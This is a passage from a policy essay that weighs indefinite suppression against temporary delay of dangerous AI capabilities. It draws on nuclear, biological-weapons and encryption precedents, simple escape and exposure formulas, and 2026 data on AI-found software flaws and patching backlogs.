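| 200 | 10 | 0.5 | 15 | 22% |
| 2,000 | 100 | 5 | 150 | Less than one in a million |

If the authorities catch 95% of attempts, suppression has a good chance of lasting a generation with 20 capable actors but almost no chance with 2,000. To keep escapes among 2,000 actors at 0.05 a year, the same total as with 20, the authorities would have to catch 99.95% of attempts.

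The last column matters most, because one published escape ends suppression. *Artificial Influence* (2023), an analysis of AI-driven persuasion, points out that a thief can copy a model's weights across the whole internet but can't copy stolen centrifuges, uranium ore or drugs. Posting the weights gives the capability to everyone with the hardware to run the model, rather than only to the thief.

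No inspectorate catches 99.95% of anything as easy to hide as a file, so governments would have to decide how much uncertainty to accept. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* describes how the United States and the Soviet Union tried to settle a similar question in 1963, during talks on banning all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and Washington wanted seven. Both numbers reflected political judgments about how much doubt a government could accept, rather than technical calculations, and each extra inspection was also a chance to spy. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which needed intrusive checks. An AI agreement would face the same trade-off, because better analysis of a data centre's records reveals more about permitted training runs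 as well as forbidden ones.

### Nuclear weapons and a scarce material

The control of nuclear weapons is the best precedent for lasting suppression. In March 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s. More than sixty years later, nine countries have it. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them.

A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and making either takes large, specialised plants. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) describes the resulting regime as essentially an export cartel. Its members supply nuclear material for energy and deny it to countries that want weapons. A cartel works only if its members control something others can't get elsewhere. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent in AI, since their main manufacturer, TSMC, relies on machines from a single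 Dutch supplier, ASML. But Chinese firms have strong incentives to catch up, and developers need fewer chips as algorithms improve.

Scarcity only partly explains why so few states have built nuclear weapons. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* argues that most states weighed the advantages and disadvantages of the bomb and decided against it, while a state willing to accept almost any hardship could succeed with time and luck. Pakistan's Zulfikar Ali Bhutto said his people would "eat grass or leaves" if they had to. In Sytsma's terms, the bomb's value to most governments was lower than its cost, once they counted sanctions, hostile neighbours and the protection allies already offered.

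Those inducements would work less well for AI hacking skills, partly because criminal gangs have no alliances to lose. Many people will also acquire the skills without wanting a weapon, because businesses want models that are good with code. However, AI Frontiers notes that even the oldest atomic bomb transforms a country's position, whereas the value of an AI system varies with its performance. An old hacking model may lose much of its value once defenders have repaired the flaws it can find. If that value fell as fast as the cost, the number of actors who wanted the model would stop growing. A pathogen that a model helped to design would not become obsolete like this, because human bodies can't be updated the way software can.

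Even though it can rely on monitoring a scarce material, nuclear control has required a treaty, an inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes force. In June 2025, for example, the United States bombed the Iranian enrichment sites at Natanz and Fordow.

Toner's thought experiment, in which a bomb needs less uranium every year, shows how much containment depends on the material staying scarce. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses 25 kilograms of uranium-235, in highly enriched form, as a rough estimate of what a first bomb might need. If the amount needed fell sixfold each year, a bomb would take about 700 grams after two years, and inspectors could still concentrate on enrichment plants. After six years it would take about half a gram. Ordinary soil contains about 20 milligrams of uranium-235 per tonne, so 27 tonnes, or one large lorry-load, would contain that amount. If the enrichment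 needed also fell, as Toner supposes, the plants would become easier to hide. Toner argues that an inspection regime would become more invasive and less effective at the same time.

AI may even weaken the nuclear non-proliferation regime. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) models a race between tools that help a state hide a weapons programme and tools that help others find it. In one version, two or three more states secretly pursue the bomb because AI makes up for skills they lacked and they fear that rivals are also pursuing it. If AI is transformative, the risk of undetected proliferation over ten years reaches 76%. Rapid, heavy investment in detection lowers the expected number of cases by 37.5%, but the risk is still about 59%. With only limited progress in AI, the risk is about 16%. These figures depend heavily on the model's assumptions about AI, so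 they are better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size.

### Biological weapons and a treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans an entire class of weapons but has no inspection body. The Soviet Union helped draft it and then built up the largest biological weapons programme in history. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, many of them at Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian enterprise.

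In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected otherwise but had no right to inspect the plant, and they learned the programme's scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992. A group that runs an AI model on one server has far less to hide than the Soviet programme, which employed tens of thousands of people and stayed largely hidden for more than fifteen years.

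Governments later tried to add inspections to the convention, but the talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspections would expose commercial and defence secrets without reliably catching cheats. Uppsala University (2026) reports that nearly 40% of arms control agreements have no oversight at all, and describes this as a fragile political choice.

Although biological weapons programs are hard to detect, few states are known to have built biological arsenals since 1972, and terrorists have rarely used such weapons, because few actors tried. Armies found the weapons unreliable and dangerous to their own side, and would-be terrorists lacked the skill. The sect Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo in 1993 but harmed nobody, because it had grown a strain used in animal vaccines.

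In the escape formula, halving the share of actors who try reduces escapes exactly as much as halving the share that inspectors miss. Expert advice from AI could raise the low number of attempts, because Aum Shinrikyo could have learned from it that its strain was harmless. Hacking never had a comparable period of restraint, since criminals and spies were breaking into computers long before AI models could help them.

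### Encryption and cheap computing

Encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the intended recipient can read them, resembles AI more closely than either kind of weapon does. It is software that anyone can copy, and it became cheaper to run every year.

For about thirty years after the Second World War, the US government and its allies kept most advanced work on encryption secret, and outsiders could do little without expensive machines. In 1977 three researchers at MIT devised RSA, which lets strangers exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a key, and they soon published it. Most people still could not use it because few owned a fast enough computer, but by the early 1990s many did.

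The US government treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program that brought strong encryption to personal computers, and copies soon spread abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years under arms export law before dropping the case. Protesters wore T-shirts printed with source code for the RSA encryption algorithm, and MIT Press published PGP's code as a book, which could legally leave the country. The government also proposed a chip that would have let officials unlock private communications, but hardly anyone bought it.

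Cheap computing also undermined the export rules by making the encryption they allowed easier to break. American companies could export only encryption with short keys, and in 1995 a French student broke a message encrypted this way in eight days by trying every possible key on the machines he had access to. Banks and online shops needed stronger encryption. The government moved most commercial encryption off its munitions list in 1996 and removed most of the remaining restrictions in 2000.

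Encryption controls therefore worked while the technology was expensive to use, and failed within about a decade after it became cheap. AI weights share the features that caused this failure. They cost almost nothing to copy, ordinary businesses want them, and the hardware that runs a given ability keeps getting cheaper. The business demand is an example of what Koonin, in a paper on AI regulation, calls the beneficial applications problem and considers a hard constraint on any regime for controlling AI development.

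Encryption was hard to suppress, but that does not show that suppression would be wrong for AI. Encryption mainly protects people, so the failure of the controls made online banking and private messaging safer. If it had mainly helped thieves break into bank accounts, its spread would have been a disaster, and officials would have seemed right to try to stop it.

### The case for suppression

Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares inventions to balls drawn from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, or shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn one yet, but it doesn't know how to uninvent a technology.

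Bostrom asks readers to imagine that physicists in the 1930s had found an easy way to release nuclear energy, such as passing an electric current through a metal object between two sheets of glass. Anybody could have destroyed a city from a kitchen. Governments could not have hidden the discovery for long, nor could they have banned glass, metal and electricity. Real nuclear bombs depend on a material that is hard to produce, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than foresight.

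The danger in this example comes from three features of the present world, which Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". States cannot reliably stop small groups from committing crimes that nearly everyone condemns. No global authority can reliably solve problems that require every state to cooperate. And people's motives vary so much that a few would cause mass destruction even if they suffered greatly for it. If one adult in ten million would do so, the world has more than 500 such people. The hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless humanity leaves this condition. Bostrom does not claim to have proved it, but he thinks nobody has grounds to be confident it is false.

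For a capability of this kind, defences that work 99% of the time are not good enough. A society can recover from thousands of successful frauds, and perhaps from a badly damaged power grid, but not from several engineered pandemics. More intrusive and expensive suppression can be justified when the worst case is worse. The journalist Derek Thompson has made a related argument that AI's dangers can surprise even its developers, and that this justifies stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

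Lasting suppression would also be worth far more than a short delay. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) compares controlled access to a model with open release, counting future harm at a discount. If adversaries acquire the capability at an average rate of λ per year despite the controls, and ρ is the yearly discount rate, the share of the discounted harm from adversaries that remains is

F = λ / (λ + ρ)

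At a discount rate of 5%, controls that hold for an average of six months (λ = 2) remove only about 2% of that harm, while controls that hold for an average of 20 years (λ = 0.05) remove half. By the same equation, the case for withholding a capability is weaker the sooner adversaries get it anyway, because defenders without access lose protection in the meantime.

Supporters can add that surveillance is also getting cheaper. Bostrom describes a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software looks for signs of forbidden work, and officers check whatever it flags. A few decades ago, a government would have needed a huge number of human listeners to do this. If AI lowers the cost of watching each person as quickly as it increases the number of people worth watching, the enforcement burden in Sytsma's framework need not grow. Bostrom acknowledges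 that such a system could entrench a tyranny, and he presents it as an option for extreme circumstances.

### What the great powers have in common

A global regime needs the United States and China, and both have reasons to take part. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that every nation has an interest in limiting what terrorists can do with AI, since no government wants its own cities attacked. RAND's *Potential for U.S.-China Cooperation on Reducing AI Risks* (2025) similarly concludes that neither country alone could manage the misuse of artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most intellectual work), for instance by groups that develop new weapons of mass destruction. As a modest foundation for cooperation, it cites the two leaders' agreement in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should decide on the use of nuclear weapons.

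The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a stronger precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union were bitter enemies during the Cold War, yet they jointly promoted the treaty in the 1960s because neither wanted more countries to have the bomb. It did not require either of them to disarm first. A similar AI treaty could let the great powers keep their own models while denying dangerous capabilities to others, and they might accept this more readily than a ban that applied to themselves. China's draft export ban on hacking technology suggests that its government sees some danger in unrestricted release.

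Governments that share an interest in suppression in principle may still disagree about whom to exclude. CrowdStrike linked the Vapor Panda attacks to China, and several governments tolerate criminal hackers who attack only foreigners. Such a government gains from some of the spread that suppression would prevent. Agreement should be easier on pathogens, because a pandemic would spread beyond a rival's borders.

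The great powers would also have to get all other countries to join. Koonin observes that dozens of nations and hundreds of institutions now pursue frontier AI development with published knowledge and commercially available chips, and that no country can limit on its own what capabilities exist. Under the nuclear treaty, states without the bomb received a promise of help with civil nuclear energy. A country that accepted a permanent ban on the best hacking models would need something comparable in return, such as guaranteed help in securing its hospitals and power stations.

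### Why the restrictions would have to keep growing

In 2026 the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan answered Thompson in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They accept that AI can be misused and think restricting access may help in the short run. But open-weight models trail the frontier by only a few months, so a government that wants to keep a capability scarce for longer would need more than limits on chip exports. It would have to restrict the publication of weights, then customers' access to capable models on companies' servers, and eventually the research that companies and scientists may share.

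Kapoor and Narayanan challenge supporters to say how far they would go, and ask whether that includes requiring official approval for every new model or restricting the travel of AI researchers. They expect demands for government power to escalate as capabilities advance unless supporters state a limit. They also point out that governments did not have to rebuild the nuclear regime every few years. AI won't be the last digital technology with dangerous uses, and each new one could bring another round of restrictions.

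Their second objection is that non-proliferation is brittle because it depends on a single choke point. One breakthrough that made training much cheaper could defeat it, and a society that had relied on it would have prepared few other defences. The shock could be greater if the regime had seemed to work for a long time.

They also worry about how governments would act. They call an intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens people who are not responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. Suppression would often do all three. It would burden companies that publish models for crimes other people commit with them, and governments can issue an emergency order faster than they can pass a law, as Anthropic's customers found in June 2026.

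American governments have sought such powers before. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to put any bomb-making instructions on the internet. Congress eventually passed a narrower law aimed at people who knowingly help a crime. Kapoor and Narayanan also link the growth of the FBI's surveillance powers to the terrorism that followed the invention of dynamite.

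Suppressing a dangerous model would restrict liberty far more once the model could run on a home computer. Authorities would have to inspect private machines, scan messages for model files, or license the sale of graphics cards. Strong encryption, which governments failed to suppress, would hinder these searches, so authorities would also have to weaken it or get access to the devices themselves.

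Searching home computers for forbidden models would mostly flag innocent people. Suppose a government scans 100 million computers, 100 of which hold a forbidden model, and the scan detects 99% of those but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It would flag about 100,000 innocent owners and 99 guilty ones. A more sensitive scan would miss fewer guilty owners, but it would usually flag more innocent ones. These searches would also give officials a reason to look through the files of journalists and political opponents. Toner notes that some people in AI safety have argued for totalitarian surveillance as a long-term answer to dangerous technology, and she urges those who want milder measures to say so clearly.

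### Replies to the case against suppression

Toner opposes indefinite non-proliferation, but she also responds to critics who only object to the restrictions. She argues that showing control would be draconian and ineffective does not prevent the attacks it was meant to stop. Kapoor and Narayanan do propose an alternative, which they call resilience. Governments and companies would repair software faster, help hospitals and schools defend themselves, and control the materials needed for a biological attack.

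Kapoor and Narayanan base much of their confidence on how defenders handled earlier tools. Fuzzers, programs that feed software unusual inputs until it fails, have long found more flaws than any person could. Anyone could download them, and they became a standard part of defence, partly because defenders have fuller access to their own systems. But the comparison may understate what has changed. A fuzzer detects a crash, and a skilled person usually has to work out whether an attacker could exploit it. Mythos Preview wrote working exploits itself, and it found the FFmpeg flaw that automated tests had missed. Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge that earlier transitions were painful, and that teenagers once brought down some of the largest sites on the web.

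Kapoor and Narayanan concede that resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, and that the US federal government is not known for competence at such work. That is a fair reason to doubt resilience, but the same government would have to run the suppression regime, and a failure there could be impossible to reverse once somebody had published the weights.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose several lines of defence, covering chips, weights and the models' own safeguards. This partly answers the charge of brittleness, because the layers help against different attackers. But they do not fail independently, since a cheap open-weight model with the same ability gets round all three at once.

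Supporters of suppression can also argue that liberty would suffer more without it. After a man-made pandemic, a frightened public might accept far harsher surveillance than anything proposed today, with less debate and fewer safeguards. This is a serious argument for preventing such an attack, but it supports suppression only if suppression would prevent one. If a regime controlled the companies but missed the group planning the attack, people could end up with both the attack and the surveillance.

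A government could meet Kapoor and Narayanan's challenge by setting a limit in advance. For example, it could ban publishing models above a specified level of biological skill and rule out inspecting home computers. That would protect private life, but the control would last only until people could train a model with the forbidden skill cheaply or run one at home, so in practice the government would have chosen to delay the capability's spread.

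## What a temporary delay achieves

Delay helps only if defenders use the time. The adaptation buffer that Toner describes begins when people can clearly forecast that AI will soon have a dangerous capability and ends when the capability is widely available. In between, governments and companies know roughly what attackers will be able to do and can prepare for it.

Let B be the length of the buffer and D the time defenders need to prepare. Delay succeeds if

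B ≥ D

and defenders spend the time preparing. Toner favours two ways of making B longer. Better forecasts start the buffer earlier, which is why she welcomes companies' trials of how much their models help people with tasks related to biological weapons. Limited restrictions, such as keeping the newest models private for a while, end it later. Governments and companies can also make D shorter by preparing faster. A month saved on repairs is worth as much as a month of extra delay, and it doesn't restrict anyone's access to AI.

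In practice, defenders finish at different times, so a buffer can be long enough for some of them and too short for others. Suppose that every h months the owners of half the remaining vulnerable machines install a repair. When the buffer ends, the share still exposed is

share exposed = 2^(−B/h)

| Time for half the owners to install a repair (h) | Share exposed after 5 months | Time until 1% are exposed |
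|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 3% | 7 months |
| 3 months | 31% | 20 months |
| 12 months | 75% | 6.6 years |

An extra month of delay would reduce exposure from 3% to under 2% in the top row and from 75% to 71% in the bottom row. Where owners are slow, getting them to install repairs faster can reduce exposure far more than another month of delay.

### Avoidance, defence and remedy

The length of D also depends on what defenders are trying to do. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from an AI capability without changing how far it spreads. It describes a chain in which someone develops a capability, the capability spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Containment acts on the first two steps and adaptation on the rest.

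Their example is a criminal who uses AI to write convincing emails that trick a company's staff into revealing secrets. The company and the government can respond in three ways:

- Avoidance makes the attempt harder or more costly. The company can hide its employees' contact details, and the government can threaten the criminal with prosecution.
- Defence makes the attempt less likely to succeed. The company can train its staff to recognise such emails and let only a few people open sensitive files.
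- Remedy limits the damage if the attempt succeeds. The company can keep false documents among the real ones, so that whoever buys the stolen files can't rely on them.

Bernardi and colleagues suggest countering attacks on infrastructure with international agreements on justice, AI-assisted defence, spare systems and plans for rapid repair. They offer these as illustrations and do not assess how well each would work. Remedies are especially useful when B is short, because they do not depend on knowing which flaw an attacker will use. For example, a hospital that can work from paper records for a week is better prepared for any attack on its computers.

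Bernardi and colleagues compare adaptation with climate policy, in which governments build flood defences as well as cutting emissions. They also argue that adaptation can make open release safer, because a society that suffers less from misuse has less reason to restrict the technology.

### How long the buffer for AI hacking lasted

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it warned that such capabilities would soon spread. The buffer before that spread had arguably begun by 6 March, when *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity.

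The delay most plausibly ended in late August. On 14 August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened safeguards (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). Anthropic later tested the model on flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, and it produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview (Kumari, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, 2026). Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) concludes that attackers now had access to models similar to Mythos Preview.

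On these dates, B was just under five months if counted from April, or just under six if counted from March. Both are within the four-to-seven-month lag AISI had measured for earlier models.

For some difficult attacks, the buffer may have lasted longer. In October the security company Hacktron gave five models a working exploit for php2shell, a pair of flaws in the web programming language PHP, and asked them to adapt it to another system. Hacktron's *php2shell* reports that Mythos 5.1 succeeded in about three and a half hours and GPT-5.6 Sol in just over six. GLM-5.3 could run code on a local copy but had not broken into the remote target after more than 20 hours. The test covered a single task, and Mythos 5.1 is newer than Mythos Preview.

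Some critics think there was hardly any buffer to begin with. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort describes tests in which small open-weight models recovered much of Mythos Preview's analysis of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Fort's company, AISLE, sells competing security tools. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier (2026) also rejects the claim that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws.

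The tests made the small models' job much easier. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, the models were told which code to examine and what kind of flaw to look for. A commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* pointed out that the models spotted all 18 real flaws but raised 12 false alarms in 18 harmless cases. At that rate, someone searching a million lines of code would spend most of their time on false alarms.

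AISLE's *System Over Model* describes a more demanding follow-up test, in which a simple program scanned a whole codebase without being told where to look. Using models with as few as 3.6 billion active parameters, the program repeatedly found a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had presented as a major discovery. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* notes that Mythos may still have been better at building usable exploits.

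AISLE's results suggest that the delay was much shorter for finding flaws than for exploiting them. That would partly favour defenders, who can repair a flaw without building a complete attack. It would also mean that many of them could have started with cheap public models instead of waiting for access to Mythos.

### What defenders did with early access

By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Palo Alto Networks included more than five times as many fixes as usual in its latest release.

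These companies have staff who can repair their products. A business using Anthropic's publicly available tools can do the same, and customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Open-source software often depends on volunteers, who have to check each report, design a repair and make sure it doesn't break anything else.

Anthropic itself searched more than 1,000 open-source projects. The next table combines figures from its May report, those that Coopersmith (2026) copied from its public count on 22 May in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and those that Anthropic (2026) gave on 2 November.

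| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

Between these dates, Anthropic sent maintainers about 640 reports a month, and the maintainers fixed about 100 a month. At that rate, they would need almost four years to deal with the 4,458 unpatched reports, even if no more arrived.

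In May, Anthropic reported that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. By then, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them. If the average covers only finished repairs, it leaves out the slowest repairs.

The backlog probably contains fewer dangerous flaws than its size suggests. Anthropic sends some reports unchecked, at the maintainers' request. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of the first 34 published reports they received, confirmed six as minor and had not yet assessed nine, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Anthropic also misses some repairs, because maintainers can fix a flaw without announcing it.

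VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, is much more critical of the project. It counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's separate public ledger, 15 more than in September. That total doesn't match Anthropic's 629, and outsiders can't fully check either number because Anthropic withholds details of many flaws until their disclosure period ends. VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws it credits to Anthropic. The others may have gone unexploited because defenders repaired them in time or because attackers had little use for them.

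The main limit was human labor. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that by October Anthropic had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws. Some maintainers had already asked the company to slow down.

Anthropic and OpenAI have since put more effort into shortening D. In June Anthropic began shifting its support from finding flaws to repairing them and getting the repairs installed. In August it announced $35 million in credits for open-source security. TNW (2026) reports that the credits will pay for repairs, automated patching and designs that rule out whole types of attack. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) reports that OpenAI spent $1.2 million on one search that produced patches for 948 potential flaws in Linux, and announced a $1 billion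 programme for people who protect critical infrastructure.

AI credits can pay for drafting more repairs, but they don't give a volunteer more hours to review them. The delay was therefore most useful to companies with large security teams and to the people who use their products.

### From a finished repair to a protected system

A patch protects people only after they install it. The php2shell flaws affected PHP, which is used by about 69% of websites whose programming language outsiders can identify. The maintainers issued a patch, but Hacktron expects some systems to stay vulnerable for months or years because they rely on old software, can't be taken offline or have nobody to update them.

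The WannaCry attack of 2017 shows that two months can be too short a time to install even an existing patch. Microsoft released the patch in March, but many organisations, including many hospitals, hadn't installed it when the attack came in May. The attack disrupted about a third of England's NHS hospital trusts.

Power stations and water plants can take far longer because their control equipment often stays in service for decades, and operators may have to wait for a planned shutdown before changing it. A five-month buffer is too short to replace the equipment, but operators could use it to disconnect the equipment from the internet, restrict who can log in and practise running the plant by hand.

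Developing and distributing a vaccine also takes longer than the buffer defenders had against AI hacking. The first Covid-19 vaccines won approval about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. That was exceptionally fast and built on decades of earlier research. Vaccinating most of the world took longer still. Scientists have worked for decades on a universal flu vaccine, one of the projects Toner suggests funding.

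| Preparation | Approximate time needed (D) | Does it fit into five months? |
|---|---|---|
| A large company repairs its own software | Days to months | Usually |
| Volunteers work through the open-source reports | Almost four years at the 2026 pace | Only the most urgent |
| Users install a repair | Days to years | For some users |
| A utility replaces old control equipment | Years to decades | No |
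| A country stockpiles protective equipment | Months to years | In part |
| Scientists develop a vaccine for a new virus | About 11 months at the Covid-19 pace | No |

For measures that take years, the buffer has to begin long before the capability exists, so forecasting matters more than a few extra months of restriction. Toner thinks the buffer for models that help novices make known pathogens had already begun by early 2025, when OpenAI wrote that its models were close to providing meaningful help. Governments that started a vaccine programme then would have had more than a year and a half to work on it by the end of 2026.

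### Whether equal access favours defenders

After the buffer ends, the harm depends partly on the offence-defence balance, which is whether a capability held by both sides helps attackers or defenders more. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that shared tools have often helped defenders in cybersecurity. They cite fuzzers, the bug-finding programs that became a standard part of defence, and symbolic execution, which works out mathematically what inputs would send a program down each possible path. Defenders paid for much of the development of both.

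Software makers have several advantages over attackers who use the same tool. They can test a program before anyone else receives it, they know how it is supposed to work, and a single repair can protect millions of users. An attacker needs a flaw that the maker has missed or failed to fix.

A simple model shows when these advantages are enough. Suppose that a program has N flaws, that attackers and defenders each find any given flaw with probability p, and that defenders fix a share f of the flaws they find. If the two searches are independent, the number of flaws that attackers know about and can still use is

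usable flaws = N × p × (1 − f × p)

The next table gives the result for a program with 100 flaws.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw (p) | Defenders fix all they find | Defenders fix half | Defenders fix 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 38 | 47 |
| 90% | 9 | 50 | 80 |

If defenders fix everything they find, better tools help attackers at first and defenders later. If they fix no more than half, every improvement in the shared tools gives attackers more usable flaws. The 12% column uses the share of Anthropic's reports of flaws in open-source software that maintainers had patched by November. That share may rise, since many reports were recent and some were wrong, but it shows why defenders need more than access to a flaw-finding model.

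The model is too pessimistic in one respect, because different searchers often find the same flaws. VulnCheck counted about 1,650 duplicates in Anthropic's ledger. Defenders who search first with the same tools are likely to find many of the flaws that attackers would have found later. This is a good reason to give defenders a head start, even one of only a few months.

Critics of this optimism reply that defenders must protect everything because an attacker needs only one way in. A company that updates 99% of its 1,000 machines still leaves ten exposed. IT Brew's *With Project Glasswing, CSA warns IT pros to prepare* (2026) describes a warning from the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry group, that attackers would gain more from AI than defenders because organisations had not designed their patching and response processes for so many flaws. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that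 schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are especially at risk.

This asymmetry weakens once an attacker is inside a well-designed network, because the attacker then has to complete a series of steps and defenders may need to notice only one of them. AISI's simulated corporate network required 32 steps. An attacker with a 95% chance of getting through each step unnoticed would complete all 32 unnoticed about 19% of the time. A small organisation that keeps everything on one poorly monitored server does not have this protection.

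Access also has to be equal. According to The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*, Z.ai argues that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced tools too. The Vanguard USA reports that some researchers complain the limits on OpenAI's lower tier of vetted access leave them worse equipped than attackers who remove the safeguards from an open-weight model. Long restrictions can therefore harm the defenders they were meant to help, particularly once attackers have a comparable model.

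Defenders have fewer of these advantages in biology. A software company can send the same fix to millions of computers overnight, but health workers have to vaccinate people one at a time. Kapoor and Narayanan put more weight on making attacks harder to carry out, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

### Short buffers, complacency and simultaneous threats

The most obvious objection to relying on delay is that B may be too short. Five months was not enough for the maintainers of open-source software, let alone water companies. B could fall to almost nothing if somebody discovered a technique that made models that are already public much better at hacking, a possibility Toner raises herself.

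Supporters of delay can reply that an incomplete defence still prevents some attacks. They can add that defenders can start with the repairs that protect the most people and with measures that work against many kinds of attack, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login. This argument is persuasive for hacking, where most attacks do limited damage and victims can recover. It is much less persuasive for engineered pandemics, because millions of people could still die even if half the population were protected in time.

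Delay can also make people complacent, as Kapoor and Narayanan fear non-proliferation would. A quiet period can have the same effect. In early autumn, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had been released openly in April, since little had visibly changed in the month after GLM-5.3's release. A wave of serious disclosures and reported hacks followed, which some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous about it.

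Whether a delay leads to complacency depends on how people manage it, and deadlines and funding can reduce the risk. Companies and governments prepared for the year 2000 computer problem partly because everyone knew the date. A government that holds back a model could publish the expected release date of an open equivalent and require hospitals and utilities to report their progress in preparing. Early access prompted action under Project Glasswing, where Mosk found that firms with access more than doubled their disclosures. Organisations without access are a greater worry, because they may hear that someone is handling the problem and wait.

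Several dangerous capabilities could also arrive together. Suppose two threats each have a six-month buffer and each require four months' work from the same specialists. Either would be manageable alone, but if both buffers begin on the same day, the specialists will finish the second job two months late. Governments can reduce this conflict by training more people and investing in resources that help in many emergencies, such as spare hospital capacity, but both take time.

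Toner concedes that adaptation may fail if AI advances very quickly. She imagines several new kinds of misuse arriving within a few years, along with economic disruption, geopolitical turmoil and perhaps a loss of control over superintelligent systems. She is not optimistic about society's chances in that scenario. Even a single threat could cause enormous damage if the buffer were very short or the preparations very hard. She still prefers using each buffer to prepare over trying to restrict access indefinitely, but she wants governments and companies to treat the preparations as large, urgent projects.

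## Controlling the materials and services an attacker still needs

One way to prepare for a capability's spread is to control the other things an attacker needs. Someone who learns from a model how to make a pathogen still needs biological material, equipment and somewhere to work. Sytsma calls these "pathway-specific inputs" because each kind of harm requires different ones, and suggests they may stay scarce and governable after the models no longer are.

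Suppose an attacker has to spend C to obtain the AI capability and I on everything else:

cost of an attack = C + I

If C starts at $1 million and falls sixfold each year, while I stays at $500,000, the total falls from $1.5 million to about $528,000 after two years and about $501,000 after four. It can never fall below I, however cheap the model becomes. A policy that raises I therefore keeps its effect as C falls, unlike one that raises C.

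An input has to meet four conditions to be a good choke point:

- Attackers cannot do without it.
- They cannot easily replace it with something else.
- Few enough suppliers sell it that a government can supervise them.
- AI does not make the input itself cheap.

Electricity meets the first two conditions, for example, but it is useless as a choke point because almost everyone can buy it.

### What AI did for novices in a laboratory

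In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that a biological attack requires materials, specialised equipment and tacit know-how. Tacit know-how is skill that people learn by practice and find hard to put into words, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. If AI could teach it to anyone, an important barrier would disappear.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. One randomly assigned group could use the internet but no AI, while the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked without human guidance on tasks that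 resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus in the trial was a harmless one used in gene therapy.

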